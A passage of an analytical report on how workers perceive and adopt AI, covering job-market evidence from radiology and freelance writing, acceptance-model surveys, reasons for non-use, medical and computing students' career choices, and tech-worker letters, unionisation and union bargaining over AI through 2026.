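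Employers are still short of radiologists. Carey's *Radiologist job listing analysis reveals employer patterns* describes an analysis of 4,333 US job listings from the first quarter of 2026, which found standard daytime salaries of around $500,000. The ACR cites a federal projection that the supply of radiologists will meet 90% of demand in 2038. The share of radiologists leaving the profession each year also rose, from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022. The ACR suggests burnout as a possible cause. Fear of AI could in principle have contributed, but the rate had already reached 2.0% by 2019.

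The shortage gives radiologists some protection from job loss. If supply meets 90% of demand, each radiologist would have to read about 11% more scans to close the gap. AI that raised output by less than this would shorten waiting lists without making anyone redundant. Larger gains could reduce the number of radiologists hospitals need, unless cheaper and quicker reading led doctors to order more scans.

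Radiology therefore offers only limited evidence of what happens when AI does much of the work. Issue Number One (2026), a publication of the City University of New York's journalism school, reports that around 30% of US radiologists used AI routinely in 2025. One of them, Moriarity, who calls himself an AI optimist, told the publication that current algorithms add work because someone has to check their output. The radiologists who told Huisman and colleagues in 2019 that AI would change their role without replacing them have been right so far.

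Freelance writers have had the opposite experience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which writing jobs on one online platform fell by 2% in the four months after ChatGPT's release, and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2%. It also cites research that found a sharp fall in demand for freelance writing and translation and a 24% rise in demand for machine-learning programming. These results support the reports of lost income from novelists and translators, and because they come from platform records, they don't depend on who chose to answer a survey. The effects may have appeared so early because a client can simply stop hiring a freelancer, whereas a hospital has to dismiss a radiologist or wait for one to leave.

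### Why worries about misuse have no comparable record

Employers report wages and staff numbers every month for reasons unrelated to AI, so economists can compare AI-exposed jobs with unexposed ones, and younger workers with older ones, over many years. Nobody keeps a similar record of how often people forge videos, clone voices or approve AI output without reading it.

People who misuse AI on purpose try to hide it, and the most successful fakes go unnoticed. Counts of reported cases also depend on how hard people look. If investigators find 1% of AI-assisted frauds one year and 2% the next, the count doubles even if the number of frauds stays the same. A victim who reports a fraud may not know whether the caller's voice was synthetic, and the same criminal might have called without AI.

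Careless use of AI is visible only when someone discovers a mistake. A radiologist who signs a report without looking at the scan leaves the same signature as one who studied it for ten minutes, and because most scans are normal, most such reports will be correct. Economists can compare programmers with cooks to measure AI's effect on employment, but false information reaches readers in every occupation, so there is no unaffected group to compare. For the rarest and worst harms, such as terrorism, several years without an incident are weak evidence about the risk, while four years of payroll records covering millions of people reveal a great deal about employment.

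Authors can at least search pirated collections for their own books. Hospitals could record careless use themselves, because scan-viewing software can log which images a doctor opened and for how long. If a hospital drew 1,000 AI-assisted reports at random and found 20 whose scans nobody had opened, it would estimate the rate of unopened scans at 2%, accurate to within about one percentage point. Measuring fraud would need something closer to a crime survey, in which interviewers ask a random sample of the public whether anyone has deceived them. Such a survey would also count victims who never told the police.

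## What the attitudes do to adoption and career choice

A radiologist who fears that AI will take her job could refuse to use it or try to master it before her colleagues do. If she worries more about what a software company will do with her patients' scans, she might use AI at home but never at work. A medical student with either concern could choose another specialty. These choices are hard to observe, so most researchers ask people what they intend to do.

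### The technology acceptance model

The usual framework for studying why people accept or reject computer systems is the *technology acceptance model*, which Fred Davis introduced in 1989. According to Marikyan and Papagiannidis's *Technology Acceptance Model* (2023), people use a technology if they intend to, and they intend to if they find it useful for the task and easy to use. In both studies in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (1989), Davis found that usefulness was more closely linked to use than ease of use was. He suggested that ease of use may matter mainly because people find an easy tool more useful.

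Later researchers added the influence of colleagues and, more recently, the sense that AI threatens one's profession. Pye, Hazell and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Threat as a Barrier to NHS Psychology Professionals’ Adoption*, included both when they surveyed 201 psychology staff in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) between March and July 2025. About a third were fully qualified and most of the others were trainees. In simplified form, their model is a regression:

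$$I = \beta_U U + \beta_E E + \beta_S S + \beta_T T + \varepsilon$$

Here $I$ is the intention to use generative AI in clinical work, $U$ is its perceived usefulness, $E$ its perceived ease of use, $S$ the influence of colleagues and supervisors, $T$ the perceived threat, and $\varepsilon$ everything else. Each variable combines several ratings and has a standard deviation of 1. The threat ratings were about AI reducing clinicians' autonomy, influence and ability to give good care.

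The coefficient for threat, $\beta_T$, was −0.20. If two psychologists find AI equally useful and easy to use, and their colleagues encourage it equally, but one feels one standard deviation more threatened, the model predicts that her intention to use AI will be 0.20 standard deviations lower. On a bell curve, she would be at the 42nd percentile if the other were at the 50th. The coefficient for usefulness was 0.67, so a psychologist who found AI one standard deviation more useful would be at the 75th percentile. A rise of 0.3 standard deviations in usefulness would therefore offset a rise of one standard deviation in threat.

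Adding threat to the model raised the explained variation in intention only from 78.3% to 78.7%, probably because people who feel threatened by AI also tend to find it less useful. Pye and colleagues also tested a second kind of threat, to a person's sense of self, which had a coefficient of −0.16. When they put both kinds in the same model, neither had a reliable effect, because people who felt one mostly felt the other.

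These ratings are closer to worry for the profession than to fear of losing one's job. Other versions of the model measure distrust and risk. Alsalloum, Badr and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance and Readiness for AI Among United Arab Emirates–Based Health Care Practitioners*, surveyed 182 practitioners and found that acceptance rose with trust in AI (0.45) and fell with perceived risk (−0.14). Their model did not fit the answers especially well, with an error measure of 0.091 when researchers usually want 0.08 or less. *Attitudes, perceptions, and factors influencing the adoption of artificial intelligence* reports that 71.6% of the health workers it studied in Saudi Arabia were willing to adopt AI. They worried mainly about diagnostic errors and legal responsibility rather than job replacement.

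### Why intention is not adoption

Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw (1989), in *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*, gave 107 people a one-hour introduction to a computer system, asked whether they intended to use it, and checked their use 14 weeks later. Early intentions correlated with later use at 0.35, which accounts for only about 12% of the variation in use. Intentions at the end of the 14 weeks correlated with use at 0.63, but by then people had formed habits, and many were probably describing what they already did. Most surveys about AI ask about intention and use in the same questionnaire, so their figures are more like the later correlation than the earlier one.

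Researchers predict intention to use AI better than actual use. For software developers, the model in *What Needs Attention?* (2025) explains 66% of the variation in intention to use generative AI and 33% of the variation in use. Pye and colleagues explained 78% of the variation in intention and about 45% in use. They asked about intention on the assumption that staff had "access and permission", which many NHS staff may lack, so a psychologist could report a strong intention but have no approved tool to use.

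The large coefficient for usefulness may also be partly an artefact of the questionnaire, because the ratings of usefulness and of intention to use AI may overlap. Pye and colleagues checked this with a ratio that approaches 1 when two sets of ratings are indistinguishable, and got 0.88. Some overlap is likely, since people who have decided to use AI will seldom call it useless.

A better test is to change people's beliefs about usefulness and see what they do. Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) did this in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*. Between November 2023 and January 2024, they surveyed about 18,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and told a random group of them how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save on their own tasks. The information changed workers' beliefs, and the change was still present two weeks later, but it had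 no effect on whether they used ChatGPT.

In the same survey, the time workers thought ChatGPT would save on a task correlated only weakly with their intention to use it (0.27) and with whether they had already used it (0.19). When workers thought ChatGPT could halve the time for a task, those who had used it before planned to use it within two weeks in 36.3% of cases, compared with 3.3% for those who had never used it.

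Perceived usefulness is the strongest predictor of intention to use AI in these surveys, but the experiment raised it without changing what people did. The coefficient of −0.20 for threat is therefore weak evidence that reassuring psychologists would lead more of them to use AI. The experiment doesn't refute the acceptance model, since later versions include permission and support, which many workers in the experiment lacked.

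### Fear as a cause

Even if anxious workers are less motivated, anxiety may not be the reason, since a pessimist may both worry about AI and dislike her job. In *The Impact of AI-Induced Job Replacement Anxiety on Work Motivation*, a paper from Keio University in Japan, Yamada, Kursim and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of anxiety with an *instrumental variable*, a factor that affects motivation only by changing how anxious people are. They used the International Labour Organization's score for how much of an occupation's work generative AI could automate. A worker's pessimism doesn't affect this score. If people in high-scoring occupations are more anxious and less motivated, the method attributes the difference in motivation to the anxiety.

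Between December 2025 and February 2026, 9,117 employed people in Japan who had used AI answered an online survey. About 17% agreed at least somewhat that they were anxious about AI replacing their job, and 47% strongly disagreed.

The simplest version of the calculation takes two steps. With other characteristics held equal, workers whose occupations scored one standard deviation higher on exposure rated their anxiety 0.11 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7. Their engagement with work was 0.23 points lower on a scale from 3 to 12. Dividing the second difference by the first gives the estimated effect of one point of anxiety:

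$$\frac{-0.23}{0.11} \approx -2.1$$

This effect is implausibly large. The average engagement score was 7.8, so a three-point rise in anxiety would take an average worker to about 1.4, below the lowest possible score. The most likely explanation is that exposed occupations differ in other ways. Clerical work, which has high exposure, may be duller than nursing with or without AI. Yamada and colleagues adjusted for education, income, hours and type of employment, but their data did not let them adjust for broad occupation. The method divides by a small difference in anxiety, which magnifies any such error. If exposed jobs were 0.1 points less engaging for reasons unrelated to AI, the method would add about 0.9 points to the apparent effect of anxiety.

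In their main analysis, Yamada and colleagues treated each rating as a category instead of a number. They repeated the analysis with a Japanese index of automation risk, and some results held up better than others.

| Outcome | Main analysis | Simple linear version |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement and sense of meaning at work | Both fell steadily as anxiety rose | Both fell |
| Wish to quit | Rose | No effect |
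| Doing only the bare minimum | No significant effect | Rose |
| Psychological distress | No significant effect overall | No significant effect |

With the Japanese index, distress also rose significantly, whereas in the main analysis it rose only among people aged 35 or under and the self-employed. The wish to quit rose among people aged 35 or under and over 55 but fell among those in between, who may have the most to lose by leaving a long-term Japanese employer. Anxious self-employed people seemed more engaged and less inclined to leave, but that result is doubtful because there were only 587 of them and the exposure score hardly predicted their anxiety.

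Yamada and colleagues expected anxiety to reduce effort because of an economic theory by Shapiro and Stiglitz. In this theory, employers pay workers enough that they don't want to risk dismissal by slacking. The wage $w$ has to satisfy

$$w \ge rV_U + \frac{e\,(r + b + \pi + q)}{q}$$

where $rV_U$ is what being unemployed is worth to the worker, $e$ the cost of making an effort, $q$ the chance that the employer catches a slacker, $r$ the rate at which the worker discounts the future, $b$ the ordinary chance of losing the job and $\pi$ the chance of losing it to AI. If $r$ is 0.05, $b$ is 0.10 and $q$ is 0.5, the last term is 1.3 times the cost of effort when AI poses no threat. It rises to 1.5 times if the worker sees a 10% chance of replacement. Someone who expects to lose the job anyway has less to lose by slacking, so without a pay rise she should do less. The mixed result for doing the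 bare minimum gives this part of the theory little support. Yamada and colleagues suggest that workers who feel threatened may keep working hard to show that they are worth keeping.

For adoption, the main limitation is that only respondents who had used AI received the survey's detailed questions about it. The analysis therefore leaves out the 51% who had never used AI, so the results cannot show whether fear kept some of them away.

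*Understanding AI Anxiety in the Workplace* reports a randomised experiment, which avoids the problem of unmeasured differences between people. Researchers exposed some of the 314 participants to stories that stressed AI's control over humans. The stories raised their anxiety about job replacement, by an amount that depended on how useful they thought AI was. So fear of job loss can rise even when nothing about a person's job has changed, and some differences between surveys may come from what respondents had recently read. In a second study, of 1,189 people, those who saw AI as controlling humans also tended to be more anxious about their jobs. Both studies measured anxiety, not behaviour. To find out whether fear changes adoption, the researchers could have offered everyone an optional AI tool after the stories and counted who opened it.

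Research on doctors has come closer to measuring refusal to use AI. Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl (2022), in *Identity Threats as a Reason for Resistance to Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 164 medical students and 42 experienced physicians between 2017 and 2019. Participants read about "Sherlock", a fictional system based on IBM's Watson that recommended treatments and agreed with expert cancer panels 90% of the time. Those who feared that doctors would lose control over decisions and care were more likely to resist the system. Students felt more threatened than physicians and resisted more.

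Jussupow and colleagues report that fear of losing expert status affected resistance only through a threat to the person's sense of self, and that this threat went with less resistance. If both are true, fear for one's status made people less resistant, which contradicts their conclusion, so I would not rely on that part. They also measured resistance by asking whether people wanted Sherlock to change how they worked. This is not the same as refusal, because a doctor can dislike the change and still use the system.

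### The reasons people give

Humlum and Vestergaard asked Danish workers why they did not plan to use ChatGPT for tasks where they thought it could halve the time. The most common answers were that they needed training (42%) and that their employer restricted its use (36%). Fewer than 9% cited fear of becoming redundant or dependent on the technology.

Occupations vary around that average. Customer service representatives, second on Anthropic's list of the most exposed occupations, did avoid ChatGPT because they feared replacement or dependence. Journalists and teachers resisted it because it made their work less enjoyable. Among workers who expected large time savings, 82% of financial advisers faced some obstacle, compared with 35% of software developers.

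Some workers may have given a more acceptable reason in place of their real one. ChatGPT needs no special training, and workers who had tried it were 28% less likely to say that they needed some. Chicago Booth's *Which Workers Are Embracing AI?* reports that women mentioned training more often than men, but men were more likely to sign up for information about using ChatGPT at work. Some people who say they need training may not want to use ChatGPT, and it is easier to tell a government statistics office that you lack training than that you fear being replaceable. The share held back by fear may therefore have been above 9%, though probably still well below the share held back by rules and inexperience.

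American workers mentioned fear of replacement more often, but their most common concern was distrust of AI. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 workers in 104 occupations how they envisioned using AI in their daily work, and 28.0% expressed fears or other negative feelings. Of these, 45.0% doubted AI's accuracy or reliability, 23.0% feared replacement, and 16.3% were concerned about the absence of human qualities such as a personal touch or creative control. About 13% of all participants therefore expressed distrust, and about 6% feared replacement.

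Among the NHS psychology staff, 146 people explained why they did not use AI in clinical work. The most common reason was ethical concerns, mostly about confidentiality and data protection, which 70 people raised. Threats to professional identity and lack of trust each came up 36 times. The respondents who described a threat mainly meant losing skills through lack of practice, and Pye and colleagues did not report job loss as a separate reason.

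Among employees who had AI available at work but did not use it, 46% told Gallup, the American polling company, that they preferred to keep working as they did, and 43% that they were concerned about data privacy, security or compliance. Among people who used AI infrequently, the shares were 36% and 38%. Privacy concerns alone do not explain refusal, since many people who have them evidently still use AI a little. UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, reports from the same poll that about a quarter of non-users had tried AI and found it unhelpful, and that roughly a fifth felt they lacked the skills. Jones (2026), in *Why your employees aren’t using AI*, adds that some cited fear of replacement, but gives no percentage.

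| Reason | Danish workers who expected large time savings, 2023–24 | US workers who voiced concerns, 2025 | NHS psychology staff explaining non-use, 2025 | US non-users with AI available, reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing the job | Under 9%, including fear of dependence | 23% | Not a separate reason | Mentioned, no figure |
| Distrust or poor results | Not given | 45% | 25% | About 25% had found it unhelpful |
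| Employer's rules or lack of support | 36% | Not given | 21% | Not given |
| Lack of training or experience | 42% | Not given | 23% | About 20% |
| Privacy, security or ethics | Not given | Not given | 48% | 43% |

Fear for one's job is not the leading reason in any column. The Danish figure for employers' rules is probably out of date, because the same researchers later found that most employers in exposed occupations had encouraged or introduced chatbots. The share who fear for their jobs could also have grown since then, as AI became able to do whole tasks.

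Privacy is the survey category closest to worry about misuse, but it covers two attitudes. A psychologist may distrust what an AI company will do with her patients' notes, which is a worry about misuse, or she may only be afraid of breaking her hospital's rules. Hospitals often make those rules because a manager worries about misuse. That manager's concern can stop hundreds of employees from using AI, even if none of them shares it, and a survey would record their reason as "employer's rules".

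### Medical students and radiology

Medical students who think AI threatens a specialty can choose another before they spend years training for it. In *Factors associated with choosing diagnostic radiology as a future specialty*, AbuAttallah, Qrareya and colleagues (2026) surveyed 427 Palestinian medical students and interns between November 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 32.1% agreed that AI would replace radiologists in their lifetime, and 40.0% thought it would reduce the number needed.

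Of the 300 students who gave a definite answer about radiology, 102 were considering it. Only 22.5% of them expected AI to replace radiologists, compared with 36.4% of those who were not considering it. That means 24% of the students who expected replacement were considering radiology, compared with 39% of the rest. If the belief caused the whole difference, removing it would have raised the share considering radiology from 34% to about 39%.

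There are good reasons to doubt that it did. The students who had ruled out radiology were also more likely to agree that AI would make radiologists more capable (60.6% against 52.9%) and that radiologists should embrace it (60.6% against 43.1%). They agreed more with all four statements about AI, favourable or not, so part of the gap may exist because they agree more readily in general. Students who have chosen surgery also have no reason to look closely at whether radiology will survive.

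When AbuAttallah and colleagues then adjusted for several factors at once, beliefs about AI were not among the factors they reported as independently linked to interest in radiology. Students without experience of radiology research had much lower odds of considering the specialty (odds ratio 0.14), as did those without early radiology lectures (0.26). The most common reasons students gave for not choosing radiology were a preference for another specialty, not wanting to do radiology all the time, and radiation.

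The students in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, all already drawn to the specialty, were more pessimistic than the Palestinians considering radiology about both replacement (31.2% versus 22.5%) and falling demand (nearly 50% versus 28.4%). Many students evidently remain interested in radiology despite these expectations. A one-time survey misses those who gave up on radiology earlier because of AI. To count them, researchers would need to ask students in their first year and again when they apply for a specialty.

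If fear of losing work to AI turns students away from radiology, it could cause harm even if it is mistaken. Where radiologists are already in short supply, fewer trainees would mean longer waits for patients and more pressure on hospitals to rely on software. The students who chose radiology anyway would probably have more secure jobs.

### Computing students

Computing students have reacted to the same fear partly by learning more within their field. In *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence*, Farooqi, Pu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 28 students at the University of Toronto and interviewed 25 of them. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, the students averaged 4.82 for having learned more within their field, or felt motivated to, because of AI, 4.29 for feeling discouraged from certain roles or industries, and 3.21 for having considered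 leaving their field. Anxiety therefore affected their plans within computing more than their commitment to staying in it.

In the interviews, many students described taking AI courses, using AI tools more or planning to specialise in AI at graduate school. Others added a second subject that they thought AI was less likely to affect. Students saw web development and software engineering as vulnerable, and quantum computing and AI research as safer. But two graduate students who planned to work in AI doubted it was safe. One expected the field to become overcrowded, and the other feared layoffs even at a large company. International students were under extra pressure because they needed a job to stay in Canada.

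The study is small and its participants were volunteers. Farooqi and colleagues emphasize that 23 of the 28 students gave a 4 or higher for stress about their careers, but 12 of those gave exactly 4, the neutral answer. Only 11 students, or 39%, agreed that they were stressed. Like the surveys of developers, the study doesn't include people who had already left the field.

Farooqi and colleagues also describe research by Wang and others in which two kinds of AI anxiety had opposite effects on students. Anxiety about having to learn AI reduced their motivation to learn, while anxiety about being replaced increased their motivation to learn for outside rewards, such as a job. This is another reason not to combine the two in a single anxiety score.

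### Refusal, hurried uptake, and selective or hidden use

Refusal to use AI is linked mainly to distrust, concern about data and a preference for working as before. The evidence is moderately strong because surveys in different countries and professions agree, but it consists mostly of people's own explanations. Fear of job loss is less strongly linked to refusal, except among customer service staff. Threats to professional autonomy are linked to lower intentions to use AI and more resistance, but participants in the studies of autonomy did not have to decide whether to use a real system. A hospital could test how much data concerns matter by giving a random half of its non-users an approved tool that keeps records in-house and comparing how many in each half start using AI.

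**Hurried uptake** goes with fear of replacement and of falling behind. Among the Japanese AI users, 26% were at least somewhat anxious about keeping up with AI, while 17% were anxious about losing their job to it. The Toronto students' behavior fits the idea that such fears make people learn faster. This evidence is weak because it comes from one small interview study and from surveys that did not follow anyone over time. Daily users in Anthropic's survey of Americans were calmer, but that doesn't rule out fear as a cause of uptake, since fear may have led some of them to start using AI and regular use may then have calmed them. Employers can also cause hurried uptake, as at the Danish company that measured each employee's progress with AI.

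The best evidence is for selective use, because researchers can compare the same people across tasks. In the NHS survey, 47% of respondents used generative AI at least weekly in their personal lives and 21% did so in clinical work. The shares who never used it were 14% and 41%. Shao and colleagues had workers consider how much they enjoyed each task and how secure their job was before rating how much they wanted AI to do the task. On average, workers favoured automation for 46.1% of the 844 tasks. Strong views were rare, with average ratings of 4 or more out of 5 for 7.1% of tasks and 2 or less for 6.2%. Where workers wanted automation, the most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work. Developers who trust AI output only when they can easily check it are making a similar distinction. Concern about errors and confidential data seems to explain more of this selectivity than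 fear of job loss, although employers' rules also explain some of it.

People are likely to hide their use of AI when they expect others to think less of them for it. Pye and colleagues cite research suggesting that clinicians who appear dependent on AI may seem less competent than their peers. Several of their respondents also felt that using AI would be like cheating. Secrecy protects people from others' judgment, but not from the feeling that they are cheating.

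Suppose AI saves a worker time worth 3 units to her, but she would lose 4 units from her colleagues' disapproval. Using it openly leaves her 1 unit worse off, and refusing gains her nothing. If she hides it and has a 10% chance of being found out and losing 10 units, she expects to gain 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 2 units, so she does best by hiding it. A worker who thinks that using AI is itself dishonest would refuse, because she would know what she had done even if nobody else did. This fits the NHS answers, in which only six of 146 people mentioned the influence of others as a reason for not using AI.

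The evidence on hidden use is the weakest of the four, because people who hide it from colleagues may also hide it from researchers. The interviewees who told Anthropic about stigma were willing to discuss it, but others may not have been. Researchers could get around this by giving a random half of respondents a list of four harmless statements, such as "I worked late last week", and asking only how many are true of them. The other half would get the same list plus "I used AI for work without telling my manager". If the averages were 1.9 and 2.2, the difference would imply that about 30% had used AI secretly, without any individual having to admit it.

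## Letters, strikes and contract demands

People risk nothing by answering a survey about AI, but protesting at work can lose them a promotion, months of pay or their job. Protests therefore show which worries people will take risks for, though the risks vary widely. Hossam Nasr, a Microsoft engineer, learned that the cloud service he worked on supplied AI tools to the Israeli military, and in October 2024 he organised a vigil on the company's campus for people killed in Gaza. Microsoft fired him by phone the next day, according to In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*.

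Other signatories had little to fear from their employers. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324. The signatories asked the US government to support work on the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. They worried about competition and the speed of automated AI research, a concern closer to loss of control than to job loss or misuse.

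### Protests about military use, surveillance and the climate

Most later letters follow the model of the one Google employees wrote in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. The letter, reproduced in South Asia Citizens Wire's *We believe that Google should not be in the business of war* (2018), demanded that Google cancel the project and adopt a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology". It also warned of damage to Google's reputation, which gave managers a commercial reason to listen. More than 4,000 people signed, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018).

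According to Fortune (2018), Google first defended the contract as a test on non-classified images, in which the software only flagged pictures for people to review. After several employees resigned, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and pledged to avoid weapons work that violated international norms. The employees had asked for more, since the pledge still allowed Google to sell AI to armies for other purposes. In 2024, staff at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, wrote a letter against Google's military contracts, but by then Google was selling the laboratory's technology through its cloud business. One employee told TIME that military work "isn’t really our decision any more". Google removed the 2018 pledge from its website in February 2025.

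Amazon employees have protested about a wider range of harms. In 2018 some objected to the sale of face recognition to the police (Fortune (2018) quotes their letter), and in 2019 more than 8,000 signed a letter on climate change. Their newest large letter, from November 2025, covers climate, surveillance and jobs together. Paoli (2025), in *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*, reports that more than 1,000 employees signed, out of about 1.53 million. The full text, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Let’s Bring AI Hype Back Down To Earth*, makes three demands:

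- Amazon should run all its data centres on new, local renewable energy and stop building custom AI that helps oil companies drill.
- Groups of non-managers should have a say in whether and how their teams use AI, and in any layoffs or hiring freezes that result.
- Amazon should not supply AI for violence, surveillance or mass deportation.

The demands on energy and violence express second-order worries, although the environmental harm comes more from building and running AI than from any particular use of it. The demand for working groups is mostly about displacement. The signatories complained that Amazon was making them use AI "while investing in a future where it’s easier to discard us". Amazon told Paoli that the charge of abandoning its climate commitments was "categorically false", and on job cuts it referred him to a memo calling AI the most transformative technology since the internet.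 Fortune (2026) reported in June that members of the group were still pressing for limits on the company's data-centre expansion.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon set off the largest protests of 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. The letter "We Will Not Be Divided", signed by employees of Google and OpenAI, urged their companies to refuse the same uses. It had more than 200 signatories on 27 February (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026) and nearly 900 by 10 March (Fortune, 2026). Some employees also filed a court brief in support of Anthropic, a competitor, and OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned.

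OpenAI nevertheless signed a contract with the Pentagon, saying that it protected the same limits, though some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. On 27 April, more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked their chief executive to refuse all classified military work (AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026)). They may have thought this safer than a list of forbidden uses, because Google's staff can't easily check what happens on a secret network. They said their responsibility came from their "proximity to this technology" (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026)).

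Within days, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". A DeepMind researcher who had drafted 25 pages of alternative contract terms writes in Transformer that senior policy staff never responded to them. He learned of the deal late at night from a group chat and has since resigned.

Google's staff had less success in 2026 than in 2018, when a letter and a few resignations were enough to make the company drop a trial project. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that employees said layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had weakened their bargaining power. The market for military AI had also grown. According to The Next Web, Google had a share in a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract and supplied Gemini to 3 million defence personnel, so meeting the staff's demands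 would have cost it far more than dropping the 2018 project.

### From letters to a union

DeepMind staff in London responded by trying to form a union, which is harder for an employer to ignore than a letter. In May 2026 they asked Google to recognise the Communication Workers Union and Unite. They wanted Google to end the American and Israeli militaries' use of its AI, restore the 2018 pledge, create an independent ethics body, and give individuals the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. The Communication Workers Union announced that 98% of its voting members at DeepMind backed the bid, but Nolan doesn't give the number of members, so the figure shows little about support across the office.

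Google declined to recognise the unions and offered mediated talks instead, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that can order a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that their officer accused management of treating the talks as a "box-ticking exercise", and that Google replied that it had acted in good faith throughout.

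Some people left before any vote. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently. She stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, used up her sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasts her with researchers who have quit other jobs because AI might one day turn against humanity, whereas she objected to what armies were already doing with her employer's products. The BBC spoke to several others who had resigned or were about to (quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*, 2026). Resigning is strong evidence of conviction, though somewhat weaker for people with rare skills, who can expect to find another job quickly.

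### Bargaining about jobs

In 2023 the American screenwriters' union, the Writers Guild of America, struck for 148 days, and the performers' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118. AI was one of several issues, alongside pay from streaming.

Screenwriters mainly feared that a studio could generate a poor first draft with AI and hire a writer only to repair it, since writers usually earn less for a rewrite than for an original. Under their guild's 2023 agreement, AI output doesn't count as an earlier draft, and a studio can't use it to reduce a writer's pay or credit. Studios must tell writers when material they hand over is AI-generated, and they can't require writers to use AI. The guild reserved its right to challenge the use of members' scripts as training data. These terms don't prevent a studio from commissioning fewer scripts, but the guild also won minimum numbers of writers for many television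 series, which protect jobs whatever the reason for the cuts.

Performers bargained mainly over digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a person's face, body or voice. Under their 2023 agreement, a studio must get the performer's consent and describe how it intends to use the replica. A studio that wants an entirely synthetic performer in a role must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. Members approved the agreement with 78% of the vote, but some opponents thought its AI terms were too weak.

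Video-game performers went on strike over AI in July 2024. Their July 2025 agreement added the right to suspend consent to new material from their digital replicas during a strike. Without that right, a company could respond to a strike by generating dialogue in the strikers' voices.

The demand for consent covers both fear of job loss and worry about misuse, which surveys try to separate. A background actor may fear that a studio will scan her once and never hire her again, while a star with plenty of work may only want to stop a studio from making him appear in scenes he would refuse to play.

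Nurses' campaigns mostly oppose unsupervised use of AI. In April 2024, members of the California Nurses Association protested outside a Kaiser Permanente hospital in San Francisco under the slogan "Trust nurses, not AI". They objected to hospitals introducing AI without testing it enough or giving nurses a say, and Kaiser replied that AI does not replace human assessment. If software rates patients as less ill than they are, a hospital may assign fewer nurses to the ward, which threatens both the patients and the nurses' jobs. Nurses who insist that a person must be able to overrule the software are also defending their profession's standing.

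### Whether job security decides the demand

These demands are another test of the expectation that secure people worry most about misuse and insecure people about their income.

| Group | Demands about their own work | Demands about how others use AI | Demands about professional judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google staff, 2018 | None | No warfare technology | None |
| Amazon staff, 2025 | A say in AI-related layoffs | Clean energy; no AI for violence, surveillance or deportation | A say in whether teams use AI |
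| Google and OpenAI staff, early 2026 | None | No mass surveillance or killing without human oversight | None |
| DeepMind union supporters, 2026 | None among the published demands | No use by the US or Israeli military | A right to refuse projects |
| Screenwriters, 2023 | AI drafts cannot cut pay or credit | Disclosure of AI material | No obligation to write with AI |
| Performers, 2023 | Payment for replicas | Consent before copying | Notice of synthetic performers |
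| Nurses, 2024 | No replacement of nurses | Testing before use on patients | Nurses can overrule software |

DeepMind and the screenwriters fit this expectation best. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), an article sympathetic to the union, reports that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years because its researchers are hard to replace. Screenwriters, who move from one contract to the next, put pay and credit first.

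Amazon is the clearest case of staff protesting about AI's wider harms while their own jobs were at risk. The company announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025, the month organisers began collecting signatures for a staff letter about AI, according to HR Grapevine's *1,000 Amazon staff sign letter to raise alarm over AI impact* (2025). The signatories included warehouse workers, supermarket cashiers and senior engineers. Yet two of their three demands concerned the climate and the people Amazon's customers watch or deport. Google employees also felt less secure than in 2018 and still protested about war. Even at DeepMind, fear of job loss and worry about misuse are not fully separate, since union supporters told Steinhorn that they wanted to organise before companies could claim that automation had made researchers replaceable.

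A better explanation for much of the pattern is that people make demands of whoever can grant them. Google's staff can ask the company to turn down a Pentagon contract because Google sells the product. A screenwriter's employer decides whether to replace writers, but it doesn't control how armies use AI. British novelists, who have no employer to strike against, mostly wanted changes in the law.

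Workers can raise any concern in an open letter, but unions bargain mainly over pay and working conditions. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind's legal position is that staff may negotiate over hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts the company accepts. If the committee agrees, the union's official demands could turn to pay and hours even if every member joined because of Gaza. Only 3.7% of American computer and mathematical workers belong to unions, which helps explain why their worries usually appear in letters. That could change in Britain, where a new law gives unions a right to enter workplaces. Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Google will let another union, Prospect, recruit there.

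### What signatures leave out

Fewer than one in a thousand Amazon employees signed the 2025 letter. The others may have disagreed, never seen it, cared about something else or been afraid, and the number of signatures doesn't show which. Google's spokesman noted that some DeepMind staff oppose a union, but nobody has published how many.

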